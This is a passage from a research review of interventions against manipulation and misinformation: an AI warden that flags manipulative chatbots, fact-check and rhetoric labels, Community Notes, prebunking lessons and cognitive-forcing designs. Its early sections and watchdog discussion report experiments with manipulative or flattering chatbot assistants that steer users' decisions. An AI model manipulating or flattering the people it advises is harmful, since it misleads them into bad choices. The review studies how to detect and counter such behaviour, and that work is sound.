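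Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. It prevented about 35 bad decisions for every 100 manipulative conversations and caused about 9 for every 100 honest ones. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, so it prevented far more bad decisions than it caused. If all bad decisions were equally harmful, the warden would do more harm than good once fewer than about one conversation in five was manipulative. That threshold would be lower where manipulation does more damage than a false alarm, as when a user hands over all her personal files. For someone whose assistant is nearly always honest, the warden would need to raise far fewer false alarms.

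The false alarms show that good advice can easily look like pressure. In the hiring task, the warden flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it flagged an honest adviser for "consistently emphasizing" the fund with the best expected return. Other false alarms did little damage. When the warden flagged a coding assistant's reasonable request to read a folder, users typically offered the assistant just the files or text it needed.

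Besides identifying manipulation, the warden gave advice on the decision itself. It told one investor to stick to her calculations because they gave her the best way to maximise her return. Such advice could help someone who never thinks about manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the warden's presence, its alerts and its advice.

In simulations where language models played the users, manipulative assistants succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain itself in full messages than when it could only show a fixed risk notice. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the difference may be smaller for human users.

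Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which means they now have to judge when to believe the warden as well as the chatbot. The 8.6-point loss doesn't show how well they did this, since it averages over all the honest conversations, including any in which the warden stayed silent. A better measure would compare what people did immediately after false alarms and after correct ones. If they followed both equally often, they would only have moved their uncritical trust from the chatbot to the warden.

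## What do labels on misinformation do to belief in labelled and unlabelled content?

Fewer than a thousand people have taken part in trials of live annotations on chatbots, and most of them saw only a manipulative chatbot. Labels on social media posts have been studied for much longer. Facebook began tagging false stories as "Disputed" after the 2016 American election, and researchers have since shown tens of thousands of people mixtures of true and false posts, only some of them labelled. These experiments can show how a label on one post affects belief in the posts around it.

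### A verdict on the claim or a comment on the wording

Most of these labels are fact-checks, which mark a claim as false. The tags in DISARM and the watchdog's alerts are rhetoric warnings, which point out only how the writer presents the claim.

Suppose a post reads, "Wake up! This vaccine killed 300 children in Ohio and they're hiding it." A fact-checker who found no such deaths would label the post false. A rhetoric warning would flag the appeal to fear, and would be correct even if the deaths had happened. The same invented figure in a dry sentence about vaccine safety would deserve a fact-check label but no rhetoric warning.

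### How much fact-checks reduce belief

The strongest evidence comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts, and some, chosen at random, saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. The labels reduced belief in false posts by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%, according to MIT IDE's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). These are relative reductions, so if 40 in 100 people would believe a false post without a label, about 29 would believe it with one.

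Martel and Rand also developed a measure of trust in fact-checkers, using a survey of 1,000 people. The labels had less effect on people with low trust, but even among the most distrustful, belief fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggest that people may accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. They also suggest that people may worry that sharing a labelled post will damage their reputation, though this wouldn't explain why belief fell.

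*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), an experiment with 2,049 people, found that labels reduced trust in false posts whether they were attributed to fact-checkers, the platform, other users or an AI. The AI's labels reduced it slightly more than the others did. Evidence on which source works best is mixed, though. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than an AI's did.

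A label's effect may depend on the reason it gives. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) describes an experiment in which an automated fact-checker gave its main reason for flagging a post. People were more willing to share the post when the reason was how it was spreading than when the reason concerned existing knowledge or the source. A warning about rhetoric has a similar weakness, because it gives people a reason for suspicion without identifying what is wrong with the claim.

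### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so many false posts never get a label. A missing label could mean that nobody has checked the post or that someone checked it and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers who suspect unlabelled posts have been verified will believe them more than they would if no posts had labels.

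They show with Bayes' rule that this is a reasonable inference. In a simplified version of their model, where checkers never make mistakes, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true and that checkers examine 20, ten of them true and ten false. If they label only the ten false ones, 50 of the 90 unlabelled headlines are true, so an unlabelled headline is 56% likely to be true instead of 50%. If they also put a "TRUE" label on the ten true headlines they examined, 40 of the 80 unlabelled headlines are true. The probability is back to 50%, and readers can no longer infer anything from a missing label.

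In the first of two experiments, Pennycook and colleagues had 5,271 Americans rate 24 headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the perceived accuracy of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229.

The second experiment had larger effects. The researchers asked 1,568 people who share political content online which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw both the "FALSE" stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

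| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

As the model predicts, unstamped headlines gained when other headlines were stamped "FALSE", but not when true headlines were stamped too. About 38% of people who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds of stamp.

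Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase the overall spread of false news if fact-checkers label less than a third of it. The figures in the table give roughly the same threshold. A label cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4 points, so the two effects cancel out when about 32% of false headlines are labelled (6.4 ÷ 20.1). The threshold is about 26% using the main estimates from the first experiment.

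However, this calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when checkers examine fewer headlines. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so it was reasonable to infer a lot from a missing stamp. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked.

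Labels can't make a reader worse off on average if she reasons as the model assumes and knows the true rate of checking. In the example with 100 headlines, her belief falls to zero for the ten false headlines that are labelled and rises to 56% for the other 40 false ones, so her average belief in false headlines drops from 50% to 44%. Labels can do net harm only if readers overestimate how much checkers have examined.

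Other researchers have not always found the effect. In another experiment with political headlines, neither "Disputed" nor "Rated false" tags detectably changed belief in the headlines without tags. This is consistent with the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where the effect was about one hundredth of the scale, which an experiment with fewer people could easily miss. It suggests that the effect is small when the labels are discreet and people have no reason to think that most items have been checked.

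### Doubt that spreads to true content

The experiment that found no implied truth effect also tested a warning about misleading articles in general, rather than about particular headlines. This warning lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A banner above a chatbot is the same kind of warning.

Specific labels can have this side effect too. The "TRUE" stamps removed the advantage of unstamped false headlines, but people who saw both kinds of stamp were less willing to share unstamped true headlines than people who saw no stamps (35.2% compared with 40.9% in the table above). The model predicts no change here, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people also considered things other than accuracy, such as what their friends would think.

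Labels that are sometimes wrong may not help at all. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, showed 1,004 people in the United States nine true and nine false posts in imitations of TikTok, Telegram or X. When the labels were always right, both professional fact-checks and "indicators" (lists of suspicious features such as dramatic music or conspiratorial hashtags) made people rate false posts as significantly less accurate. Notes attributed to other users had a weaker effect. None of the measures significantly reduced willingness to share.

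In a second version, three of the false posts had no warning and two of the true posts had one by mistake. The improvements in people's accuracy ratings disappeared. Averaging may explain some of that loss. If the researchers averaged over all nine false posts, the three missing warnings would reduce the effect by a third even if people trusted the remaining warnings as much as before. With only about 100 people for each version of each measure, that reduction could make a real effect nonsignificant. The experiment therefore shows that errors reduce the benefit of labels, but it doesn't show that five errors in 18 posts make labels useless.

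Like DISARM's highlights, Hartwig and colleagues' indicators point to particular features of the content. But the indicators came with a statement that the post was most likely false, so their success may be due to that statement rather than the list of features.

### Flags on emotional manipulation and propaganda

Rhetoric warnings are attractive because they are easier to automate than misinformation warnings. Software can't yet detect misinformation fully automatically, but it can identify features that often accompany it, such as emotionally manipulative language (Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama, 2025). Their paper, *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, tested warnings about manipulative content on 945 Americans, using both true and false health posts, and reports that people reacted differently to different types of label. This is the closest match to a rhetoric warning on a chatbot's reply.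 Including true posts was essential because accurate messages can also appeal to emotion. A doctor who begs parents to vaccinate before another child dies is using fear, and a reader who thought the warning meant the message was false would reject good advice.

How much a flag should lower a reader's belief in a post depends on how much more common the flagged language is in false posts than in true ones. If 60% of false posts and 30% of true ones used it, a reader who initially thought a post was equally likely to be true or false should put its chance of being true at one in three after seeing the flag. If false and true posts used it equally often, the flag shouldn't change her belief.

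People may also discount emotional language without being warned. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more and less emotional versions of false headlines that made the same factual claim. Without a fact-check, people believed the more emotional versions less. Flagging emotional language may therefore add little where readers are already wary, and it would miss the less emotional falsehoods, which they are more likely to believe. Similarly, Sun and Wang's participants found a chatbot's agreement less authentic when it came with praise.

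Flagging rhetoric can greatly reduce sharing. *What's in a Label?* (Jose, Geeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 1,187 people, who were 2.4 times less likely to share posts that used propaganda techniques when an indicator flagged those techniques. But propaganda can be built from true facts, so a fall in sharing doesn't show that people became better at judging what was true.

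### How Community Notes chooses what to display

Many people think professional fact-checkers are biased. Community Notes, on the social network X, is meant to avoid this problem by relying on users. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since launched similar systems based on X's published code. Meta announced that its version would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States.

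X does not simply count votes, because the larger political camp would then decide everything. Its algorithm looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ is the average rating across all notes, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and this score determines whether the public sees the note.

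Suppose 80 raters lean one way (fᵤ = 1) and 20 lean the other way (fᵤ = −1), all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Everyone in the larger camp finds note A helpful, but nobody in the smaller camp does. In each camp, 70% find note B helpful. Note A would win a simple vote by 80 to 70. But viewpoint explains much of note A's support, so the formula gives it an fₙ of 0.5 and a score of only 0.3 (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the larger camp, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the smaller one). Note B's support doesn't depend on viewpoint, so its fₙ is 0 and its score is 0.5. At the threshold of 0.4 that X was using in 2024, the public would see only note B.

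The method selects notes for agreement between the two camps rather than for truth, so a correct note may never appear if its subject divides them. In the data from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), X displayed only 10.1% of the notes that volunteers wrote, though many of the others may simply have been poor.

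### Large effects that arrive late

Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that didn't. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) instead compared each post that received a note with a weighted combination of several posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the combination had spread in the same way as the noted post until the note went up.

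| | Chuai and colleagues | Slaughter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a proposed note | 237,677 | 40,078 |
| Period | October 2022 to June 2024 | March to June 2023 |
| Change in reposts after the note appeared | −62.0% | −46.1% |
| Change in total reposts | −15.3% | −11.6% |

The effect on total reposts is much smaller because most reposting happens before the note appears. Chuai and colleagues found that half of the posts with a note got it more than 18 hours after they were posted, whereas a typical post gets half of its reposts within about six hours. They estimate that notes would cut total reposts by 53% if every note appeared two hours after its post.

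Neither team could assign notes at random, and the comparison posts may have been less clearly misleading, since raters hadn't agreed on a note for them. But X's randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues describe, also found that notes reduced people's decisions to like and repost misinformation by 25 to 34%. Fewer views explain only part of the fall in reposts. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, new views fell by 13.5% after a note appeared, and reposts per view fell by about 38%.

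*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two less favourable findings. In one analysis, users gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note. Another found that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Long delays before notes appear could explain the second result, because a late note can strongly affect later readers and still make little difference to total engagement.

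These field studies measure what people do with a post, not whether they believe it. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which notes helped people identify misleading posts. People of all political views trusted the notes more than a flag with no explanation, such as "Checked by fact-checkers", which suggests an explanation is worth the extra reading.

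*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight AI bots write half of X's Community Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system X introduced in February 2026, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and volunteers help refine it. AI can speed up drafting but not necessarily agreement, because human raters still decide which notes the public sees, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

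### Which findings carry over to a chatbot's replies

If a chatbot says that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, a fact-checker can label the claim false, as on a news post. The label should reduce belief in the claim there too, even among people who distrust the fact-checker, although the size of the effect may differ. The results on sharing are a poorer guide to private chats, because people who repost a labelled claim risk looking foolish in front of their friends, and no one else sees what a user believes in a private chat.

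The implied truth effect could be stronger in a chat, because a detector can read every reply. In the watchdog experiment, the dog barked at roughly nine of the ten manipulative replies and four of the 18 ordinary ones. Only about one in 15 of the replies without a bark was manipulative, compared with ten in 28 overall, so a user could reasonably be less wary of manipulation when the dog didn't bark. But the detector wasn't checking facts, so she would be wrong to take the lack of a bark as a sign that a calmly worded claim is true, and the detector gives her no way to notice the mistake. Adding a "TRUE" label would prevent this only for claims that someone has verified.

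Much of the flattery that worries researchers contains no claim that can be verified. For example, a fact-checker can't rule on "You were right to stop speaking to your sister." We therefore can't use the evidence that fact-checks reduce belief by about a quarter to predict how well a flattery warning would work.

The method behind Community Notes depends less on facts, since volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, and people with different outlooks could in principle agree that a comment about a family quarrel is helpful. But the method requires many people to read the same text. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and few users would want strangers to rate a conversation about their family. Volunteers could more easily write notes on advice that chatbots often give, and software could then attach those notes to similar replies.

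## Does teaching people manipulation techniques in advance improve their judgement?

Prebunking teaches people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Labels and tags help only while someone supplies them, but people could in principle apply a prebunking lesson to any text, including a private chat that no fact-checker will read. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, such lessons have made participants better at recognising manipulation techniques. Researchers still dispute whether the lessons also improve people's judgement of what is true or only make them more suspicious.

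### A weakened dose of persuasion

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine's weakened germ prompts the body to make antibodies, and McGuire proposed that weak arguments could prepare people to resist stronger ones. An inoculation begins with a forewarning that someone will try to change people's minds, so that they feel threatened enough to prepare. They then see a weak version of the attack with a refutation, which gives them practice.

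The woman who might invest in her friend's café could take such a lesson before she talks to the lender's chatbot. She would learn that sellers often rush people, see an absurd example ("Only nine seconds left to borrow!"), and learn that waiting a day doesn't make a sound loan worse.

Banas and Rains (2010) pooled the earlier experiments and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than untreated people, by an average of d = 0.43. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), the protection extended to arguments that the treatment hadn't covered. Contrary to the theory, however, people who felt more threatened did not become significantly more resistant. Similarly, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* found that players' improvement was associated with their persuasion knowledge but not with any sense of threat. Learning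 about persuasion may therefore matter more than feeling threatened.

The older experiments were mostly designed to protect an opinion that people already held, so any resistance to persuasion counted as success. Prebunking against misinformation is harder because nobody knows what future falsehoods will be, so the lessons have to teach general manipulation techniques without making people distrust true messages.

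### Games and 90-second videos

In the online game Bad News, players run a fake news operation and try to win followers. They learn six techniques: impersonating experts or organisations, stirring up emotion, dividing people into hostile camps, inventing conspiracies, discrediting critics and trolling. Researchers usually ask players to rate the reliability of invented social media posts before and after the game. In the first study, players rated misleading posts as less reliable after playing (d = 0.52), but they had chosen to take part and there was no control group. *Good News about Bad News*, a randomised trial by Basol and colleagues (2020), found a similar effect of 0.60.

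Most people won't give a game the time it takes, so Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five 90-second videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. Each video warned viewers about one technique, explained what is wrong with it, and illustrated it with a harmless joke, such as a clip from *Family Guy*. More than a thousand Americans took part in each video's trial, and half of them watched a film about freezer burn instead. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, some of which used the technique while others made a similar point without it.

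The table gives the improvement (Cohen's d) in how well people distinguished the manipulative posts from the neutral ones.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
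| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On average, the videos improved recognition by about 0.5 and judgements of trustworthiness by about 0.2. Neither figure measures whether people could tell true claims from false ones, because the manipulative posts did not have to contain false claims.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of them saw a single question about which technique a headline used, such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar users who had seen no video. This effect (h = 0.09, on a scale for comparing proportions) was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. The advertisements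 cost only about five cents a view, though, so even a small benefit might justify the expense.

Viewers could also easily get the YouTube question right without recognising the technique. Every headline contained a technique, so a viewer who now saw manipulation everywhere would rarely pick "none of these". Someone who had just watched a film about false dichotomies might also choose "false dichotomy" because it was familiar.

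### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. The original researchers had compared average ratings, which do not separate better judgement from general suspicion well.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead used the ROC curve, a tool from signal detection theory. When people rate posts from 1 to 7, an analyst can count every rating of 2 or more as acceptance, then every rating of 3 or more, and so on. Each cut-off gives a share of true posts accepted and a share of false posts accepted, and these points form the curve. A reader who only becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling true posts from false ones has a higher curve. The area under the curve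 is the chance that a reader rates a random true post above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%.

When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any news false. One of the five data sets came from Basol and colleagues. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that they had shown players three true posts but left those posts out of the published results. Four teams repeated the trial for *Mixed News* with more true posts. Belief in false posts fell, as it had in the original trial, but belief in true posts fell by the same or nearly the same amount.

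Extra suspicion has a drawback because people already doubt too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, collected 303 comparisons from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of them, but in 203 they made more mistakes about the true items than the false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that some mistakes can do much more harm than others. In their example, rejecting good evidence for vaccines probably does more damage than believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

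The theory's supporters responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, and neither made them more suspicious in general.

Both sides accept the same test but get different results. Simchon and colleagues had far more data, so they could have detected a gain too small to show up in five studies. They also included videos, whereas the earlier reanalysis covered only two games. But the psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot,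 adding more of them won't correct it.

A third analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Its results support the critics, which makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to sample size. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at discriminating. Paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without making them stricter, so some of their mistakes may come from a lack of effort rather than knowledge.

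Some of the critics' evidence also comes from overlapping authors. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also co-wrote *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), which found no evidence that Bad News helped people judge Indian headlines, although an earlier study in India had found an improvement. Stafford mentions one independent experiment, by Hoes and colleagues, in which training made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false information.

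### Spotting the technique without judging the claim

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as a right answer. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that most trials of this kind used invented posts, which researchers chose because they contained a manipulation technique, not because they were false. Suppose a reader has learned to reject anything emotional. If all ten unreliable posts in a test are emotional and none of the ten reliable ones are, she scores 20 out of 20. If the test instead uses real news, and six of ten false headlines and five of ten true ones are emotional, she correctly rejects six false headlines and correctly accepts five true ones. Her score drops to 11, barely better than guessing.

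In five studies with 7,286 people, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, training on emotional manipulation helped participants identify it but didn't help them tell truth from falsehood. Their judgement improved only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether the content is true. The training seems to have taught people to recognise emotional manipulation without teaching them what to conclude from it.

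People also have to notice the technique without being asked about it. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the evidence comes from tests that ask about techniques directly. They report that inoculation was of limited use when people saw emotional content in a feed.

### How long a lesson lasts

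Most trials test people immediately after the training, including 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. The older experiments that Banas and Rains pooled suggest protection lasts over short delays and declines after about two weeks. Newer results vary. In the research on COVID-19 misinformation, a brief lesson still helped after seven days, but the gains from a more elaborate five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up.

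*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier findings that the training's effect decays exponentially when people do nothing to strengthen their memory of the lesson. The effect shrinks by the same fraction in each equal period, so if it halved in two weeks, it would fall to a quarter in four.

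With regular reminders, the effects of Bad News remained detectable for up to 13 weeks. Neuroscience News reports that a team from Oxford, Cambridge and other universities compared texts, videos and a game in five experiments with more than 11,000 people. The texts and videos could still help a month later, while the game's effect faded sooner. Boosters, which refreshed people's memory of the lesson, made the effects last longer.

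A booster preserves whatever the lesson taught, including excessive suspicion. In the analysis of 30 experiments, people were better at discrimination three to four weeks after a lesson, but they were also stricter. Leder and colleagues addressed both problems by adding exercises with feedback to inoculation games, which improved discernment. Feedback is a plausible remedy because it can show players when they have rejected something true.

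### Lessons about chatbots

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Those who had read the text did not adopt significantly fewer wrong suggestions, and they ignored more of the correct ones. On this evidence, the text left them slightly worse off.

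*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* offers an explanation, arguing that people need to experience an AI's failures for themselves because facts about those failures aren't enough. Yet the general warning that Orchinik and Rand gave before political chats cut persuasion by about half, even though it was only a paragraph of facts (a forewarning, in inoculation theory) and included no practice.

The difference may be due more to the two tasks than to the two lessons. Someone can resist a political chatbot by keeping her existing opinion, but a student who doubts an answer to a puzzle still has to work out whether it is wrong, and reading about ChatGPT's limits doesn't help her do the maths.

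The political result doesn't show better judgement either, because Orchinik and Rand chose issues that mostly have good arguments on both sides, so participants had no correct opinion to reach. They leave open whether the same warning paragraph would make people resist a chatbot that was talking them out of a conspiracy theory. They also measured opinions straight after the conversation, which followed soon after the warning. Their housing experiment did include a firmer measure than a slider. For one of the five outcome items, participants chose which of two opposing organisations should receive $100.

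Results from other kinds of chat are less encouraging. Neither briefing in the watchdog experiment had a significant effect by itself, and Marvel and Ju's warnings about flattery did not reduce overconfidence.

### A briefing on falsehoods written by AI

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people manipulation techniques without making them more doubtful in general. They used an AI model to help catalogue the techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They wrote a briefing that described 13 groups of techniques, how common each is, and which ones tend to appear together, such as fear and conspiracy. Readers practised on three claims and received feedback. The full version also included a reminder that a claim can use a persuasion technique and still be true.

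The researchers assigned 749 Americans to five groups, which received the full briefing, the briefing without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Each person rated how believable 20 claims about recent events were, from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones.

The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not significant. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a slight loss to a gain of more than half a point. The chance of rating a true claim above a false one (the area under the ROC curve) rose from 76% to 80%. This difference was just significant (p = .047), but it was a secondary measure.

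The briefing seems to have helped most with claims that people reported as unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This makes sense, since people who already know the facts have less need of clues from the wording. Help with unfamiliar claims is also more useful, because fact-checkers haven't reached new claims. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have changed their answers.

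The briefing did not make people cynical. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, and a test the researchers had planned in advance ruled out all but small differences, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to detect harm. But people made little visible use of what they had learned. Even minutes after the briefing, only 4.1% of their explanations for their ratings of false claims named a technique from it, compared with 1.3% among people who were not briefed.

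The reminder mattered more for an AI reader than for people. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the list of techniques, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96. People given only the list showed no such fall in belief, so a briefing that works on a simulated reader still needs to be tested on people.

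All of these claims were short written statements, not replies in a conversation, and the techniques came from false news, which limits how much such a briefing could help against flattery. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the catalogued claims. Appeals to liking, which usually include compliments, and appeals to scarcity, such as false deadlines, each appeared in only 5 to 7%. The café investor is likely to meet those last two, but a briefing that followed these proportions would spend most of its time on other techniques. She would also learn little from it about a reply that calmly agrees with her and leaves out the case against.

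## Which measures against over-reliance on AI advice improve judgement?

A prebunking lesson reaches people before they open a chatbot. Designers of AI advice tools have instead tried to intervene while people are deciding, by making them pause, explaining the advice, or marking the parts that may be wrong. Most of their experiments use tasks with a known right answer, so researchers can tell whether people judge the advice better or just trust it less.

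### Two ways to misuse advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Researchers studied it in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, the opposite error to under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. People rely on a system appropriately when they avoid both errors, case by case. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will perform well without exercising any judgement.

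A single score can hide this. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right about three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The additions raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right gives a less flattering result:

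| | Overall advice only | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 68% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 64% |

People simply followed the AI more often, which raised their scores because it was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, both groups would have scored about 56%.

### Making people think before they accept

In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

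Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other versions each required a step before the suggestion appeared: clicking a button, committing to their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
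| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall performance. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people succeeded 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with explanations, which wasn't a significant difference.

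The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. On these figures d′, the measure of discrimination, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing probably did more than make people distrust the AI. It gained 19 correct answers per 100 meals that the AI got wrong, but lost about 5 per 100 that the AI got right. At those rates, forcing lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong on fewer than about one question in five.

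Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The evidence is mostly correlational, in that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Average trust was only slightly lower with the forcing designs (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9), and neither trust nor willingness to use the system differed significantly. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

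The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of full tasks completed correctly from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it more. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. However, both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove.

Later results have been mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. This may be because the tasks differ. Someone who pauses over a photograph of a meal can check it again for rice, but pausing doesn't reveal what a patient will do next month. In the watchdog experiment, requiring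 people to reply in writing to each alert had no clear advantage either.

Asking people questions may help more than delaying them, because a question directs their attention. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of statements better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. MIT News reports a similar result from the MIT Media Lab, where people who had worked with an AI that asked guided questions later became better at detecting false news by themselves, although the questions slowed them down at first. An AI that gave direct answers was more likely to foster reliance.

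### Explanations that expose the error

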